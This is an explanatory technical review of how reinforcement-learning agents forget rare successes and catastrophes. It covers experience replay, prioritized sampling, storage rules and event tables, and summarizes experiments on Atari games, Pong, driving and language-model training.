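# Retaining high-reward and catastrophic states in reinforcement learning: methods and their evaluation

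## Stored experience, rewards and catastrophes in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions work best. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot, and after each action it receives a number, the reward. Nobody shows it the right action, so it has to learn from its own experience. Some of the most useful experiences are rare, such as a level finished once in thousands of attempts or a crash that a driving program has since learned to avoid. Ordinary training can erase what the agent learned from them. Researchers have tried to prevent this by storing rare experiences, replaying them more often, imitating them, returning to them or training a danger detector on them.

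### States, returns and value estimates

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definitions. At each step the agent is in a state, which is its situation as the learning algorithm represents it. The agent chooses an action, receives a reward and enters the next state. These four items make up one transition, and a sequence of transitions from a start to an end makes up an episode. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions.

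The return is the sum of rewards from a step onward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.5, rewards of 2, 0 and 5 give a return of 2 + 0 + 1.25 = 3.25. A value estimate is the agent's prediction of the return, either from a state, V(s), or from taking an action in a state, Q(s, a). An action can have a higher immediate reward than another but a lower value. In Bista's example, a drone serving as a flying base station is low on battery. Hovering over a crowd of users earns a high reward now, but the drone may then lose power and fail its mission, so leaving to recharge can have the higher value.

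A task with one state and three actions shows how selective memory affects such estimates. Every episode ends after one action, so the return equals the reward.

| Action | What it pays | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 every time | 2 |
| Gamble | 10 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Hazard | 3 with probability 0.99, −200 with probability 0.01 | 0.97 |

Safe is the best choice, but an agent that remembers only wins will value Gamble at 10 and prefer it, and an agent that has lost the disasters from memory will value Hazard at 3 and prefer that. Partial distortion can also change the agent's preference. Gamble overtakes Safe once wins make up more than 20% of the remembered Gamble outcomes, twice their true share. Hazard overtakes Safe once fewer than 1 in 203 of the remembered Hazard outcomes are disasters, a little under half the true share.

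### The Q-learning update

Q-learning is the method on which much of the work on replay builds. After a transition from state s to state s′, it moves the old estimate part of the way towards a new target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the step size, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. If the episode ends at s′, the target is r. The term in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the target and the current estimate. To keep trying alternatives, the agent usually acts ε-greedily, taking a random action with small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimate.

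If α is 0.1 and every try of Hazard so far has given a reward of 3, its estimate is 3. A disaster then lowers the estimate to 3 + 0.1 × (−203) = −17.3, and the agent switches to Safe. Each later, harmless try of Hazard closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 3, and after 29 of them the estimate is back above 2. About three in four runs of 29 tries contain no disaster. So an agent that uses each transition once and then discards it can forget a disaster simply because its running average favours recent outcomes.

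This version stores its estimates in a table with one entry for each state-action pair. Under mild conditions, it reaches the optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely. Most interesting tasks have far too many states for a table, so a neural network replaces it. The network can generalise from one state to similar ones, but updating it for one state also changes its estimates for others.

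### Two meanings of "catastrophic"

That side effect is called catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's loss of earlier learning when it is trained on new data. Hayes, Krishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Replay in Deep Learning*, explain that learning has to change the network's weights, and some of the changed weights were critical to what it had learned before. Forgetting occurs when the training data shifts over time, which they note is the case in most reinforcement learning problems.

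A catastrophic state, by contrast, is one that a good policy should enter rarely or never, such as a crash. The task determines which states are catastrophic, regardless of how the agent learns. Catastrophic forgetting can therefore occur without catastrophic states, as when a network forgets how to finish an easy level in a game that has none. An agent can also enter a catastrophic state without having forgotten anything, for example by driving off a cliff because it has never encountered one before.

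An agent's policy decides which data it collects, so an agent that has learned to avoid crashes also stops producing examples of them. Its network keeps training on other data, which does little to keep the value estimate for crashes low. Its estimates for rare successes can drift in the same way. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) lists the rapid forgetting of rare but useful experiences as one of two problems with discarding each transition after one update.

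### Experience replay, from Lin to the deep Q-network

The usual remedy, experience replay, predates deep learning. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, gave it this name and proposed that an agent store its transitions and present them repeatedly to the learning algorithm. Lin argued that using experiences only once is wasteful because some are rare and others, such as those that involve damage, are difficult or harmful to obtain.

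Lin tested an agent on a 25 × 25 grid, where it collected food and fled from four enemies. It received a reward of 0.4 for each piece of food and −1 for dying. After each play, the agent replayed between 4 and 12 whole plays from its latest 100, with the newest by far the most likely to be chosen. It replayed each one backwards so that credit or blame for the ending reached earlier moves sooner. Replay made learning significantly faster, but in the first of two studies it did not significantly change final performance after 300 training plays. Lin measured food collected in new environments, so the result gives no direct evidence on whether rare events stay learned.

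Lin also saw that replay could mislead an agent. Suppose an action brings a great penalty 80% of the time. If the agent has just escaped the penalty and trains on that one outcome many times, it will estimate that the action is harmless. Hazard poses the same problem with a much smaller chance of a penalty. Lin's warning rests on the observation that a collection of past experiences works as a model of the environment, in which the frequency of each outcome implicitly represents its probability. This matters for every method of selective memory, because changing which experiences the agent keeps, or how often it replays them, also changes the implied probabilities.

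Lin's agents skipped stored actions that their current policy would almost never choose, because replaying everything had given bad results. For the Q-learning agents, the cut-off was a probability of 0.01. Under this rule, an agent that has learned to avoid Hazard may stop replaying the catastrophic experience it learned from.

Two decades later replay became a core part of the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained on seven Atari games from the screen images. It beat earlier learning methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. At each step the algorithm does the following:

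1. It chooses an action ε-greedily, carries it out and observes the reward and the next screen.
2. It stores the transition in a replay buffer with room for N transitions.
3. It draws a random batch of stored transitions, computes the Q-learning target for each, and adjusts the network to shrink the squared gap between target and estimate.

Besides letting the agent reuse data, replay draws that data at random, which breaks up the correlation between nearly identical consecutive screens. The batches also mix data from many past versions of the policy. Mnih and colleagues pointed out that without this mixing, an agent whose best action is currently "left" trains mostly on what happens on the left, and the data change abruptly when the preferred action changes. Replay requires an algorithm that can learn from actions an older policy chose. Q-learning can, because its target uses the best next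 action according to the current estimates, regardless of what the agent did next.

Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that the replay buffer does not distinguish important transitions from others and always overwrites old transitions with recent ones. Replay has still remained standard. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) describes it as critical to DQN and to SAC and TD3, two widely used algorithms for continuous control. Replay has also spread to reinforcement learning for language models, where *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) stores model outputs and evicts them by age.

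### How often a first-in, first-out buffer replays a transition

The typical buffer is circular: when it is full, each new transition replaces the oldest one. Suppose it holds N transitions and the algorithm draws a batch of B, uniformly at random, every K steps. A new transition then stays for N steps, during which the algorithm draws N/K batches. Each batch contains it B/N times on average. The expected number of draws before eviction is

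(N/K) × (B/N) = B/K

and N cancels. In the later DQN set-up that Schaul and colleagues describe, B is 32 and K is 4, so the algorithm draws each transition 8 times on average. With room for a million transitions, those 8 draws are spread over 250,000 updates. With room for 10,000 they fall within 2,500 updates, and there are still 8. (Transitions that arrive while the buffer is filling get more, because they have less competition. One stored when the buffer is a tenth full gets about 19, if training has already begun.)

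The number of draws varies around its mean, but the chance that a transition is never drawn is only about e⁻⁸, or 1 in 3,000. Uniform replay therefore almost always trains on a rare event, about eight times on average, but never again once the event is evicted. More updates per step increase the number of draws but don't delay eviction. At 4 updates per step, which *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* reports as common in top-performing agents, a batch size of 32 gives 128 draws.

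Buffer size also matters because it affects how far back the data reach. In *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) varied buffer capacity and data age separately in Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, on 14 Atari games with three seeds (independent runs) per game. Fresher data generally gave better scores. The exception was a buffer of 10 million transitions, where cutting the age of the oldest data from 2.5 million updates to 250,000 sharply lowered scores on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, whose rewards are very sparse. This fits the idea that old successes are worth keeping, but the support is thin. The evidence comes from two games, and Fedus and colleagues suggest that agents trained only on new data failed to find the reward, which is different from forgetting it.

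Age and rarity combine in the three-action task. Suppose an agent correctly prefers Safe and explores on 3% of steps (ε = 0.03), choosing at random among all three actions. It tries Hazard on 1% of steps and meets the disaster on 1 step in 10,000. A buffer of a million transitions will hold about 100 disasters. A buffer of 10,000 will hold one on average, and about 37% of the time it will hold none. When it holds none, its roughly 100 Hazard outcomes are all rewards of 3. Training on them pulls Hazard's estimate towards 3, and once the estimate passes 2, the agent switches to Hazard. It then takes Hazard on 98% of steps and meets a disaster about every 100 steps, until the buffer holds enough disasters to change its preference again. A larger buffer delays this cycle, but the cycle returns if the disaster is rarer or exploration is more cautious.

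Reward clipping can also obscure how bad a disaster is. The DQN set-up in Schaul and colleagues' experiments clips every reward to between −1 and 1 for stability. In the three-action task, this would turn rewards of 2, 3 and 10 into 1 and −200 into −1. Safe would then be worth 1 and Hazard 0.98, so their values would barely differ even if the agent remembered every disaster.

### Four uses of a rare experience

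Schaul and colleagues distinguish choosing which experiences to store from choosing which to replay. Methods for rare events can also use an experience when choosing an action, or return to the state where it happened. A method may combine several of these.

- Keep it in memory. A retention rule might, for instance, protect disasters from eviction. On its own this buys little training: in a buffer of a million transitions with batches of 32, a protected disaster comes up about once in 31,000 updates.
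- Train on it more often. Prioritized sampling does this by drawing some stored transitions more frequently than others, and self-imitation trains the agent to repeat its own past actions that led to high returns. Lin tried something close to this with a robot that had to dock by bumping into its battery charger. The robot had quickly learned to avoid obstacles, so it never touched the charger and could not learn the task. After a teacher showed it one successful docking, which it could then replay, it could.
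- Use it when choosing an action. Episodic control looks up the outcomes of similar past situations, and a danger detector trained on past catastrophes can steer the agent away from a risky move. A lookup can affect behaviour at once, without waiting for thousands of small updates to a network. It is also only as good as the rule for reading the memory: an agent that goes by the best outcome on record will choose Gamble.
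- Return to its state in the environment. This can require reset access, the ability to put the environment back into a chosen earlier state, which is easy in a game emulator and usually impossible for a robot halfway through a fall. Its advantage is fresh evidence. Replaying one Gamble win a thousand times reveals nothing about how often Gamble wins, whereas going back and trying it a thousand times does.

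## Evidence that agents forget rare states

Once an agent avoids a disaster, it stops producing examples of it, and the network's estimate for it can drift. Researchers concerned about rare disasters expect this to cause a cycle in which the fatal action eventually looks best again, the agent takes it and relearns to avoid it, and the drift restarts. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) reported in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that DQN agents kept repeating fatal mistakes even in toy problems such as their hill-climbing game Adventure Seeker. They argued that a larger replay buffer would not solve this, because even if the agent kept every transition and sampled them uniformly, disasters it no longer met would make up a shrinking share of the data.

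### Why a network can forget what a table keeps

Tabular Q-learning updates only the entry for the state and action just tried. After a disaster in the three-action task, Hazard's entry stays at −17.3 until the agent tries Hazard again.

A neural network uses the same weights for many states. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. An agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. It observes a single number o, which is −c on the way out and c on the way back. Its probability of moving right is σ(wo + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and w and b are the only weights.

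Suppose the agent trains on the outward trip, and a gradient step raises the score wo + b there by 1. The step changes w in proportion to o and b by a fixed amount, so it also changes the score on the way home, by

(1 − c²) / (1 + c²)

This is 0 when c = 1, 0.6 when c = 0.5 and 0.98 when c = 0.1. At c = 0.1, almost everything the agent learns about going right on the way out also pushes it right on the way home, where it should go left. A table with two entries would not have this side effect. Wołczyk and colleagues trained the agent on the return trip first and then on the whole task. It forgot the return trip more when c was small. It also forgot more when the apple was further away, because it took longer to reach the part of the task where it could correct the damage.

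Researchers can measure the side effects of updates in large networks. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that in a typical DQN run on Atari, a single gradient update changes the preferred action in about 10% of all states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) adds that unintended changes in values and in the policy each cause more of the other. In *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that their measure of such interference correlates with unstable performance. These results show that estimates for states outside the training batch change during training, but not that an agent will forget a disaster in particular.

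### The Pong experiment

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) ran the most direct test with catastrophes in *Trial without Error*. In their version of the game Pong, it counted as a catastrophe if the agent's paddle came close to the bottom of the screen. This is harmless in ordinary Pong, but it made a simple test case because the agent could always avoid it by moving up. For about four hours, a person watched the agent and blocked every catastrophic move. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over the blocking. Each blocked attempt still brought a penalty larger than the best return the agent could achieve. The agent used A3C, which adjusts action probabilities directly from fresh experience and has no replay buffer.

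During the period of human oversight, the agent attempted a catastrophic action in about 1 frame in 166. After 200,000 frames, when it had learned to avoid catastrophes, it still attempted one in about 1 frame in 100,000, or roughly once per hundred episodes. A comparison agent that was penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them also kept causing catastrophes at a low rate.

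Saunders and colleagues tested two possible reasons why a trained A3C agent still took bad actions. A3C samples actions according to their probabilities, so even a well-trained agent will occasionally choose a bad one. Continued training might also have kept undoing what the agent had learned. They ran the agent with learning switched off, with the most probable action always chosen, and with both changes.

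| Choice of action | Learning | Attempts per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | On | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Most probable action | On | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Random draw | Off | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Most probable action | Off | 0 (0) |

When the agent kept learning, removing the randomness from its choice of actions made the attempts more than six times as frequent. Switching learning off cut the attempts by three quarters if actions were still drawn at random, and to zero if they were not. Saunders and colleagues also found that, after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between 10⁻⁹, which is appropriate, and 0.3, which is high enough that the agent will soon try the action again.

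They do not explain why the rate rose without randomness, but forgetting is a plausible reason. An agent that samples its actions at random will sometimes try the bad action while the probability of choosing it is still small, and the penalty then lowers that probability again. An agent that always takes its top choice does not receive the penalty until the bad action has become its top choice.

This experiment is good evidence that continued training brings the attempts back, but it doesn't establish that they return because catastrophes have become rare in the data, since switching learning off stops every effect of learning at once. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2018), a short conference version, gives the full cycle as the explanation but doesn't report a test that varies this rarity. Because the probability changes so much, the result could also depend on when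 the experimenters froze the agent. The experiment covers only one game, one algorithm and an artificial catastrophe.

### Interference within a single Atari game

Forgetting can also limit how far an agent gets. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) trained a Rainbow agent on *Montezuma's Revenge* with an extra reward for novelty. It quickly reached 6,600 points and then stopped improving. They made a copy, called the Memento agent, and started each of its episodes from the position where the original had got stuck. The copy reached as many as 14,500 points. An agent with fresh random weights also got past 6,600 when it started from the same position.

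The original agent did not score above 6,600 even with longer training or a larger network. Its replay buffer already contained experience from beyond that point, so the problem was not a failure to explore. Fedus and colleagues conclude that the original agent could not learn the later part of the game without damaging the behaviour that got it there. The Memento agent could forget the earlier part without harming its performance.

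They repeated the experiment across the Atari suite, starting each Memento agent from the highest-scoring position in a stored episode. The median improvement was 25% for Rainbow and 17% for DQN, and both agents improved on about three quarters of the games. Training the original Rainbow agent for twice as long gave a median improvement of about 3%, and doubling its network gave at most 7%.

Even with these controls, the Memento agent has other advantages. It spends all its time beyond the sticking point, whereas an agent trained for twice as long still spends much of its time reaching it. Starting from a single position also makes the task narrower. When Fedus and colleagues used several starting positions, the median gain for Rainbow fell to 11.9%.

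Their second experiment measures interference more directly. They divided each game into segments by score, trained the network on one segment and measured how its temporal-difference errors changed in the others. They held the learning targets fixed so that moving targets could not cause the changes. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors in all the others. In *Breakout*, training on later segments increased errors in earlier ones more than the reverse. In *Pong*, training on one segment generally reduced errors everywhere.

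The two studies measured different things with different algorithms, so the Pong result need not conflict with that of Saunders and colleagues. Segments of Pong with different scores look much alike and all occur regularly, whereas the trained agent hardly visits the forbidden strip at the bottom of the screen. Good generalisation could even make the agent more likely to enter the strip, if it learns that moving down is fine elsewhere and applies this there.

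Replay did not prevent interference in these games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the mix of game segments in Rainbow's training batches fluctuated over time, and at some stages the batches came almost entirely from one segment. Rainbow's prioritized sampling contributes to this, but Fedus and colleagues note that uniform sampling can also produce such shifts when the agent stays in a new area for a long time.

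### Skills lost before the agent can use them

Wołczyk and colleagues study the same problem in agents that start with useful skills. They divide a task into states close to the start, which the agent visits often, and far states, which it reaches only after doing well in the close ones. A pretrained agent that is good only in the far states may lose that skill while it learns the close ones. They call this a state coverage gap. An agent that is decent everywhere can also lose its skill in the far states if small errors near the start keep it from reaching them. They call this an imperfect cloning gap because it often arises when the agent has learned by copying an expert.

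One experiment in *Montezuma's Revenge* pretrained an agent from Room 7 onwards, then trained it on the whole game while testing it in Room 7 throughout. The agent's success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably before it reached the room again. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent got there, but never returned to the pretrained level.

A simulated robot arm lost its skills more completely. Its task had four stages: hammering in a nail, pushing an object, pulling a peg out of a wall and pushing an object around a wall. Pretraining had taught it only the last two. After 100,000 steps of further training, its success rate on the final stage was zero, although it still gave some of the correct actions a high probability. On the whole task, it did no better than an arm trained from scratch. When Wołczyk and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the pretrained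 actions in a stored set of states, the arm completed all four stages 80% of the time.

Their experiments with the dungeon game *NetHack* are the most relevant to the proposed cycle. They compared that penalty on stored states with a similar penalty on only the states the current agent visits. Both raised the score above the pretrained agent's 5,000 points, and the second did better, with over 10,000. But the second struggled to preserve the agent's skill at Sokoban, a puzzle level deep in the dungeon, while the first, which kept rehearsing stored expert play, preserved it. So the agent could perform well overall and still lose a skill for states missing from its training data. This evidence is about useful skills rather than disasters, and the rehearsal supplied the expert's actions as well as the states.

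### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes forgetting from justified changes in belief and from drops in performance, since a learner can lose knowledge without immediately performing worse. Its test trains a learner on data simulated from the learner's own predictions. These data contain nothing new, so if the predictions change on average, the learner has lost information. In a DQN agent learning to balance a pole (ten seeds), this measure of forgetting rose and fell with the temporal-difference error. In the paper's regression experiments, learners that forgot a moderate amount learned fastest, so an agent that forgets as little as possible is not necessarily the best learner.

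*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how a replay buffer delays forgetting. Agents trained on perpendicular parking for 500,000 steps and then on diagonal parking. PPO, which like A3C learns from fresh experience, and Drama, which learns a model of its environment, both lost much of their earlier skill. SAC kept the skill as long as its buffer held enough transitions from perpendicular parking.

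Two 2026 studies found forgetting in language models, where the rare "states" are problems the model has already mastered. One of them, *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), used a common method that compares several answers to the same problem. If all the answers are correct, the problem gives no learning signal, but updates from other problems can still change the model's answers to it. Of 1,275 later reviews of mastered problems, 269 (21%) produced both right and wrong answers.

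Luck could account for much of that figure. A model that never forgets but solves each problem 97% of the time would still give a mix of right and wrong answers in about 21% of reviews, with eight answers per problem. Qin and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a controlled comparison. Starting from one saved model, they reviewed the same problems either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 training steps. Retention fell further below that of immediate review as the delay increased.

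*Arctic-SWE* (2026) tested the luck explanation directly in models trained to fix software bugs. Training permanently dropped a task once the model had solved it in all eight attempts. The researchers sampled 900 dropped tasks for each of two models and scored the models on them at training steps 350 and 500. If the models had solved these tasks by luck, scores would already have been well below 1 at step 350, but the 4-billion-parameter model averaged about 0.95. Its average on the same tasks fell to about 0.85 by step 500, while the 9-billion-parameter model's average fell by about 0.01 or less.

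Some of the smaller model's decline came from badly formed or cut-off output, which scored −1, rather than from lost knowledge of how to fix bugs. On one of the three task collections, such failures rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200 attempts. If the 25 additional failures would otherwise have been successes, they account for about 0.04 of the 0.10 drop there.

### Other explanations for a repeated disaster

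An agent that crashes again has not necessarily forgotten anything. Each of the following explanations calls for its own test.

| Explanation | Test | Result that favours forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration noise | Set ε to 0 and see whether disasters continue | The agent's own preferred action is fatal |
| A random policy | Always take the most probable action | Attempts continue while learning is on |
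| Value estimates that were always wrong | Track estimates for a fixed set of states and actions that lead to disaster | Estimates became accurate, then wrong again |
| States the agent cannot tell apart | Compare the inputs it receives in safe and fatal states | The inputs differ, and an earlier version of the agent responded correctly |
| A disaster that pays | Compare actual returns with and without it | Avoiding it gives the higher return |

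Exploration noise alone can produce a steady rate of accidents. With ε = 0.01 and six actions, an agent randomly picks any given action about once in 600 steps. If that action is fatal at a cliff edge, the agent will sometimes fall even if its estimates are accurate.

Value estimates must be interpreted more carefully, because a rising estimate can be correct. A state near a crash becomes more valuable once the agent learns to avoid the crash. The tester therefore has to compare the estimate with the returns the current policy gets from that state, ideally by resetting the environment to it.

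An agent that receives the same input in a safe state and a fatal one can't respond differently to the two, however well it remembers past disasters. A single screen from Pong, for example, doesn't show which way the ball is moving. If this explains the failures, adding the missing information should fix them, and a frozen agent without it should keep failing. In the Pong experiment, the frozen agent attempted no catastrophic actions when it always took its most probable action, which counts against this explanation there.

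Sometimes an agent repeats a catastrophe because doing so earns more reward, rather than because it has forgotten the danger. In *Road Runner*, Saunders and colleagues treated any death on the first level as a catastrophe, but an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of that level than by going on to the harder second level. Lipton and colleagues suspected a similar trade-off between deaths and score in *Seaquest*, where their agent with a danger detector scored higher than DQN but died about as often.

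Policy churn is harder to rule out because freezing the network stops both churn and forgetting. If rarity causes the forgetting, it should get worse as the time since the last disaster grows, as in the delayed reviews of Qin and colleagues. A stronger test is to put old disasters back into the training batches and change nothing else. Lipton and colleagues ran something close to this test in their toy problems by sampling catastrophic states more often, and it did not improve on ordinary DQN. Either rarity was not the main cause there, or replaying the disasters more often was not enough to correct for it.

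## Choosing what a replay buffer keeps and samples

A sampling rule can replay old disasters only if the buffer has not evicted them. In the three-action task, whenever the 10,000-transition buffer holds no disaster, even a rule that always picked the worst stored outcome would train the agent on a harmless one.

Schaul and colleagues changed only how transitions are sampled from the buffer. They noted that erasing a transition is more final than lowering its chance of replay, so a rule for erasing may need to put more weight on diversity, such as by keeping enough old experience to prevent cycles. Bu and Chang (2020), in *Double Prioritized State Recycled Experience Replay*, applied priorities to both storage and sampling, and reported better results on many Atari games than with sampling priorities alone.

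### Prioritized experience replay

The method of Schaul and colleagues replays a transition more often if the agent predicted it badly. It measures this by the size of the temporal-difference error, δ, and works as follows:

1. The agent stores each new transition with the highest priority so far, which makes an early replay likely.
2. To build a batch, it draws transition i with probability P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α, where pᵢ is the priority. The exponent α (unrelated to the step size in Q-learning) sets the strength of the preference, and α = 0 gives uniform sampling.
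3. It gives each drawn transition an importance weight, wᵢ = (1/(N·P(i)))^β, where N is the number of stored transitions. It then divides all weights by the largest, so that they can only shrink an update.
4. It computes the current error of each drawn transition and sets pᵢ to |δᵢ| plus a small constant, which keeps every transition's chance above zero.
5. It updates the network, multiplying each error by its weight.

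A second version sorts the transitions by error and sets pᵢ to 1/rank, which makes it less sensitive to extreme errors.

Suppose a buffer holds a million transitions with an error of 0.1 and one disaster with an error of 203, the error of Hazard's first disaster when its estimate is 3. With α = 0.6, the value Schaul and colleagues chose, the agent draws the disaster about 96 times as often as any other transition. In batches of 32, it draws the disaster about once in 320 updates, compared with once in 31,000 under uniform sampling. If the algorithm caps errors at 1, as the Atari agents did, the agent draws the disaster only about 4 times as often as any other transition.

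The weights reduce this emphasis. At β = 0.4, each draw of the disaster counts about 0.16 times as much as an ordinary draw, so its total influence is still about 15 times what it would be under uniform sampling. At β = 1, its average influence is the same as under uniform sampling, but spread over many small updates instead of a few large ones. Schaul and colleagues raised β from 0.4 to 1 during training because they expected bias from uneven sampling to matter most near the end. An agent that has learned to avoid disasters therefore loses the extra emphasis on past disasters at about the time it stops encountering new ones.

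Schaul and colleagues first tested prioritization on a task where success was very rare. The agent had to choose the right action n times in a row, so random play succeeded once in 2ⁿ attempts. Prioritized sampling needed far fewer updates than uniform sampling to learn the values. On Atari, prioritized DQN beat ordinary DQN on 41 of 49 games, and the median score rose from 48% to 106% of the gap between random and human play. Prioritization also raised the median score of Double DQN, a version that reduces overestimated values, from 111% to 128% across 57 games, and made it learn about twice as fast. These scores come from each agent's best policy, so they don't show whether an agent later lost what it had learned from rare events.

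### Why a well-predicted disaster loses priority

Prediction error indicates how much the agent still has to learn from a transition. Suppose that driving off a cliff always gives a reward of −200. The first fall produces a large error, so the agent replays it often. Each replay brings the prediction closer to −200, until the error is smaller than that of ordinary transitions. If it drops to a tenth of the typical error, sampling with α = 0.6 draws the fall a quarter as often as a typical transition. In the DQN set-up that gave each transition 8 draws on average, the fall would then be drawn about twice during a full stay in the buffer, with a 13% chance of never being drawn.

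The recorded priority can also go out of date, because the algorithm recomputes a transition's error only when it draws that transition. If training on other states pushes the estimate for the cliff back up, the true error grows while the recorded one stays small. *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (Kompella, Walsh and colleagues, 2022) points out that an experience with zero error under one policy may never be replayed again, even after the policy has changed. Schaul and colleagues suggested a bonus that grows with the time since a transition was last replayed.

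Random disasters keep a high priority however well the agent has learned. Hazard's correct value is 0.97, so each of its disasters still produces an error of about 201. Errors also persist for any other outcome that the agent cannot predict, including harmless noise in the rewards. Prioritized replay can therefore use many draws on unpredictable outcomes and too few on a cliff that the agent is about to forget.

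### Later tests of prioritization

In *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) compared uniform replay with the original prioritized replay and two variants. One variant sampled in direct proportion to the error, without importance weights. The other used a learned estimate of the average error for a state and action, so that noise would cancel out. For Hazard, this average is zero once the value estimate is correct.

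Panahi and colleagues first used a chain of 50 states with a reward only at the far end, which should favour prioritization because the reward's effect on value estimates has to spread back through every state. When the agent only had to predict values and stored them in a table, all three prioritized methods learned faster than uniform replay. With a neural network, the unweighted variant's error rose early in training. The researchers think this variant sampled the rewarding transition so often that the network overestimated the values of nearby states, which raised their errors and led to even more sampling. When the agent also had to choose its actions, none of the three methods beat uniform replay on the chain.

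Recomputing every priority at regular intervals should keep priorities from going stale. In the chain environment, this helped slightly with tabular learning but not with neural networks. The chain has no catastrophic states, however, so it is a weak test of whether fresher priorities would help an agent retain them.

Panahi and colleagues then ran DQN on four standard control tasks, with 100 seeds for each method, and again found no advantage for prioritization. One of these tasks, Cliffworld, is relevant to catastrophes because falling off the cliff brings a large penalty. The average curves looked similar, but individual runs differed in stability. Some agents with uniform replay periodically collapsed even late in training. The original prioritized method and the unweighted variant had the same problem to a lesser extent, and the methods that used average errors appeared substantially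 more stable. They judged stability from plots of the runs and didn't test whether forgetting caused the collapses.

Kompella and colleagues found that prioritized replay at best matched uniform replay on four simulated-robot tasks and a lunar-landing task. It did worse as they increased α, which sets how strongly replay favors transitions with large temporal-difference errors. They suspect that these errors are too volatile to be useful for choosing what to replay, because the tasks give a reward at almost every step.

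### Four rules for long-term storage

*Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (Isele and Cosgun, 2018) compared four ways of ranking experiences to decide which to evict. The agent trained on both a small first-in, first-out buffer of new experience and a long-term memory that evicted its lowest-ranked item when full.

| Rule | What it prefers to keep | Did the agent keep its earlier driving skills? |
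|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Large temporal-difference errors | No |
| Reward | Large returns, positive or negative | No |
| Distribution matching | A random sample of everything so far | Yes |
| Coverage | Experiences with few similar ones in memory | Yes |

Isele and Cosgun trained an agent to decide when a simulated car should go or wait at road junctions without traffic signals. The agent learned five tasks in a fixed order, including a right turn, two kinds of left turn and a six-lane crossing, with 10,000 training experiences for each. They ran three trials per method and tested the agent on 100 attempts at each checkpoint, counting an attempt as a success if the car got through without a collision or a timeout. With an ordinary buffer of 1,000 experiences, the agent lost earlier skills as it learned new ones. With an unlimited buffer, it resisted forgetting and did better than separate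 networks each trained on one task. Distribution matching and coverage came close to the unlimited buffer's performance with limited memory.

They attribute the reward rule's failure to the experiences it leaves out. An agent has to learn which earlier actions led to a reward, and a memory full of rewarding moments doesn't show this. Their rule ranks each step by its discounted return, which shrinks with distance from the reward, so the first steps it discards are those that led up to the reward. Like prioritized sampling, the surprise rule favours what the agent has not yet learned, but retention requires examples of what it has already learned. Keeping the experiences with the smallest errors instead didn't work well in exploratory tests either.

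Distribution matching gives each experience a random number and keeps those with the highest numbers. After t steps, a memory with room for M experiences contains any particular one with probability M/t, regardless of its age. This preserves the true frequencies on average and works well when each task supplies a fifth of the data, but it is unreliable for retaining rare disasters. If a disaster occurs on one step in 10,000, a memory of 1,000 experiences will contain 0.1 disasters on average, and about 90% of the time it will contain none.

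In another experiment, Isele and Cosgun trained the car on 2,000 right-turn experiences and then on 25,000 from the six-lane crossing. The coverage rule kept more of the right-turn experiences and preserved that skill better. They note that it also favours outliers and rare events, which could include failures the agent would otherwise stop seeing. But coverage needs a sensible measure of similarity. In handwritten digit recognition, it did worse than usual, probably because such a measure was hard to find, while the surprise rule did relatively well. Distribution matching was the most reliable rule across the driving, grid-world and digit tests.

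### Separate buffers for notable events

A designer who knows which events matter can reserve buffer space for them. In the event tables of Kompella and colleagues, the designer writes a condition for each event, such as "the car has left the track". When the condition becomes true, the algorithm copies that step and a set number of preceding steps into the event's own table. A default table receives every step. Each table evicts only its own oldest entries, so steps from routine driving can't displace the stored steps in which the car left the track. Each table also supplies a fixed share of every batch.

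Their experiment in the racing simulator *Gran Turismo Sport* is the closest match to the cycle of forgetting that Lipton and colleagues predicted for rare disasters. The agent had to drive fast laps without leaving the course. As it improved, it went off course in very few of the roughly 1,200 steps in a lap. With uniform replay, the agent stayed on the track for a while, then began to cut corners, took penalties and recovered, and this cycle repeated.

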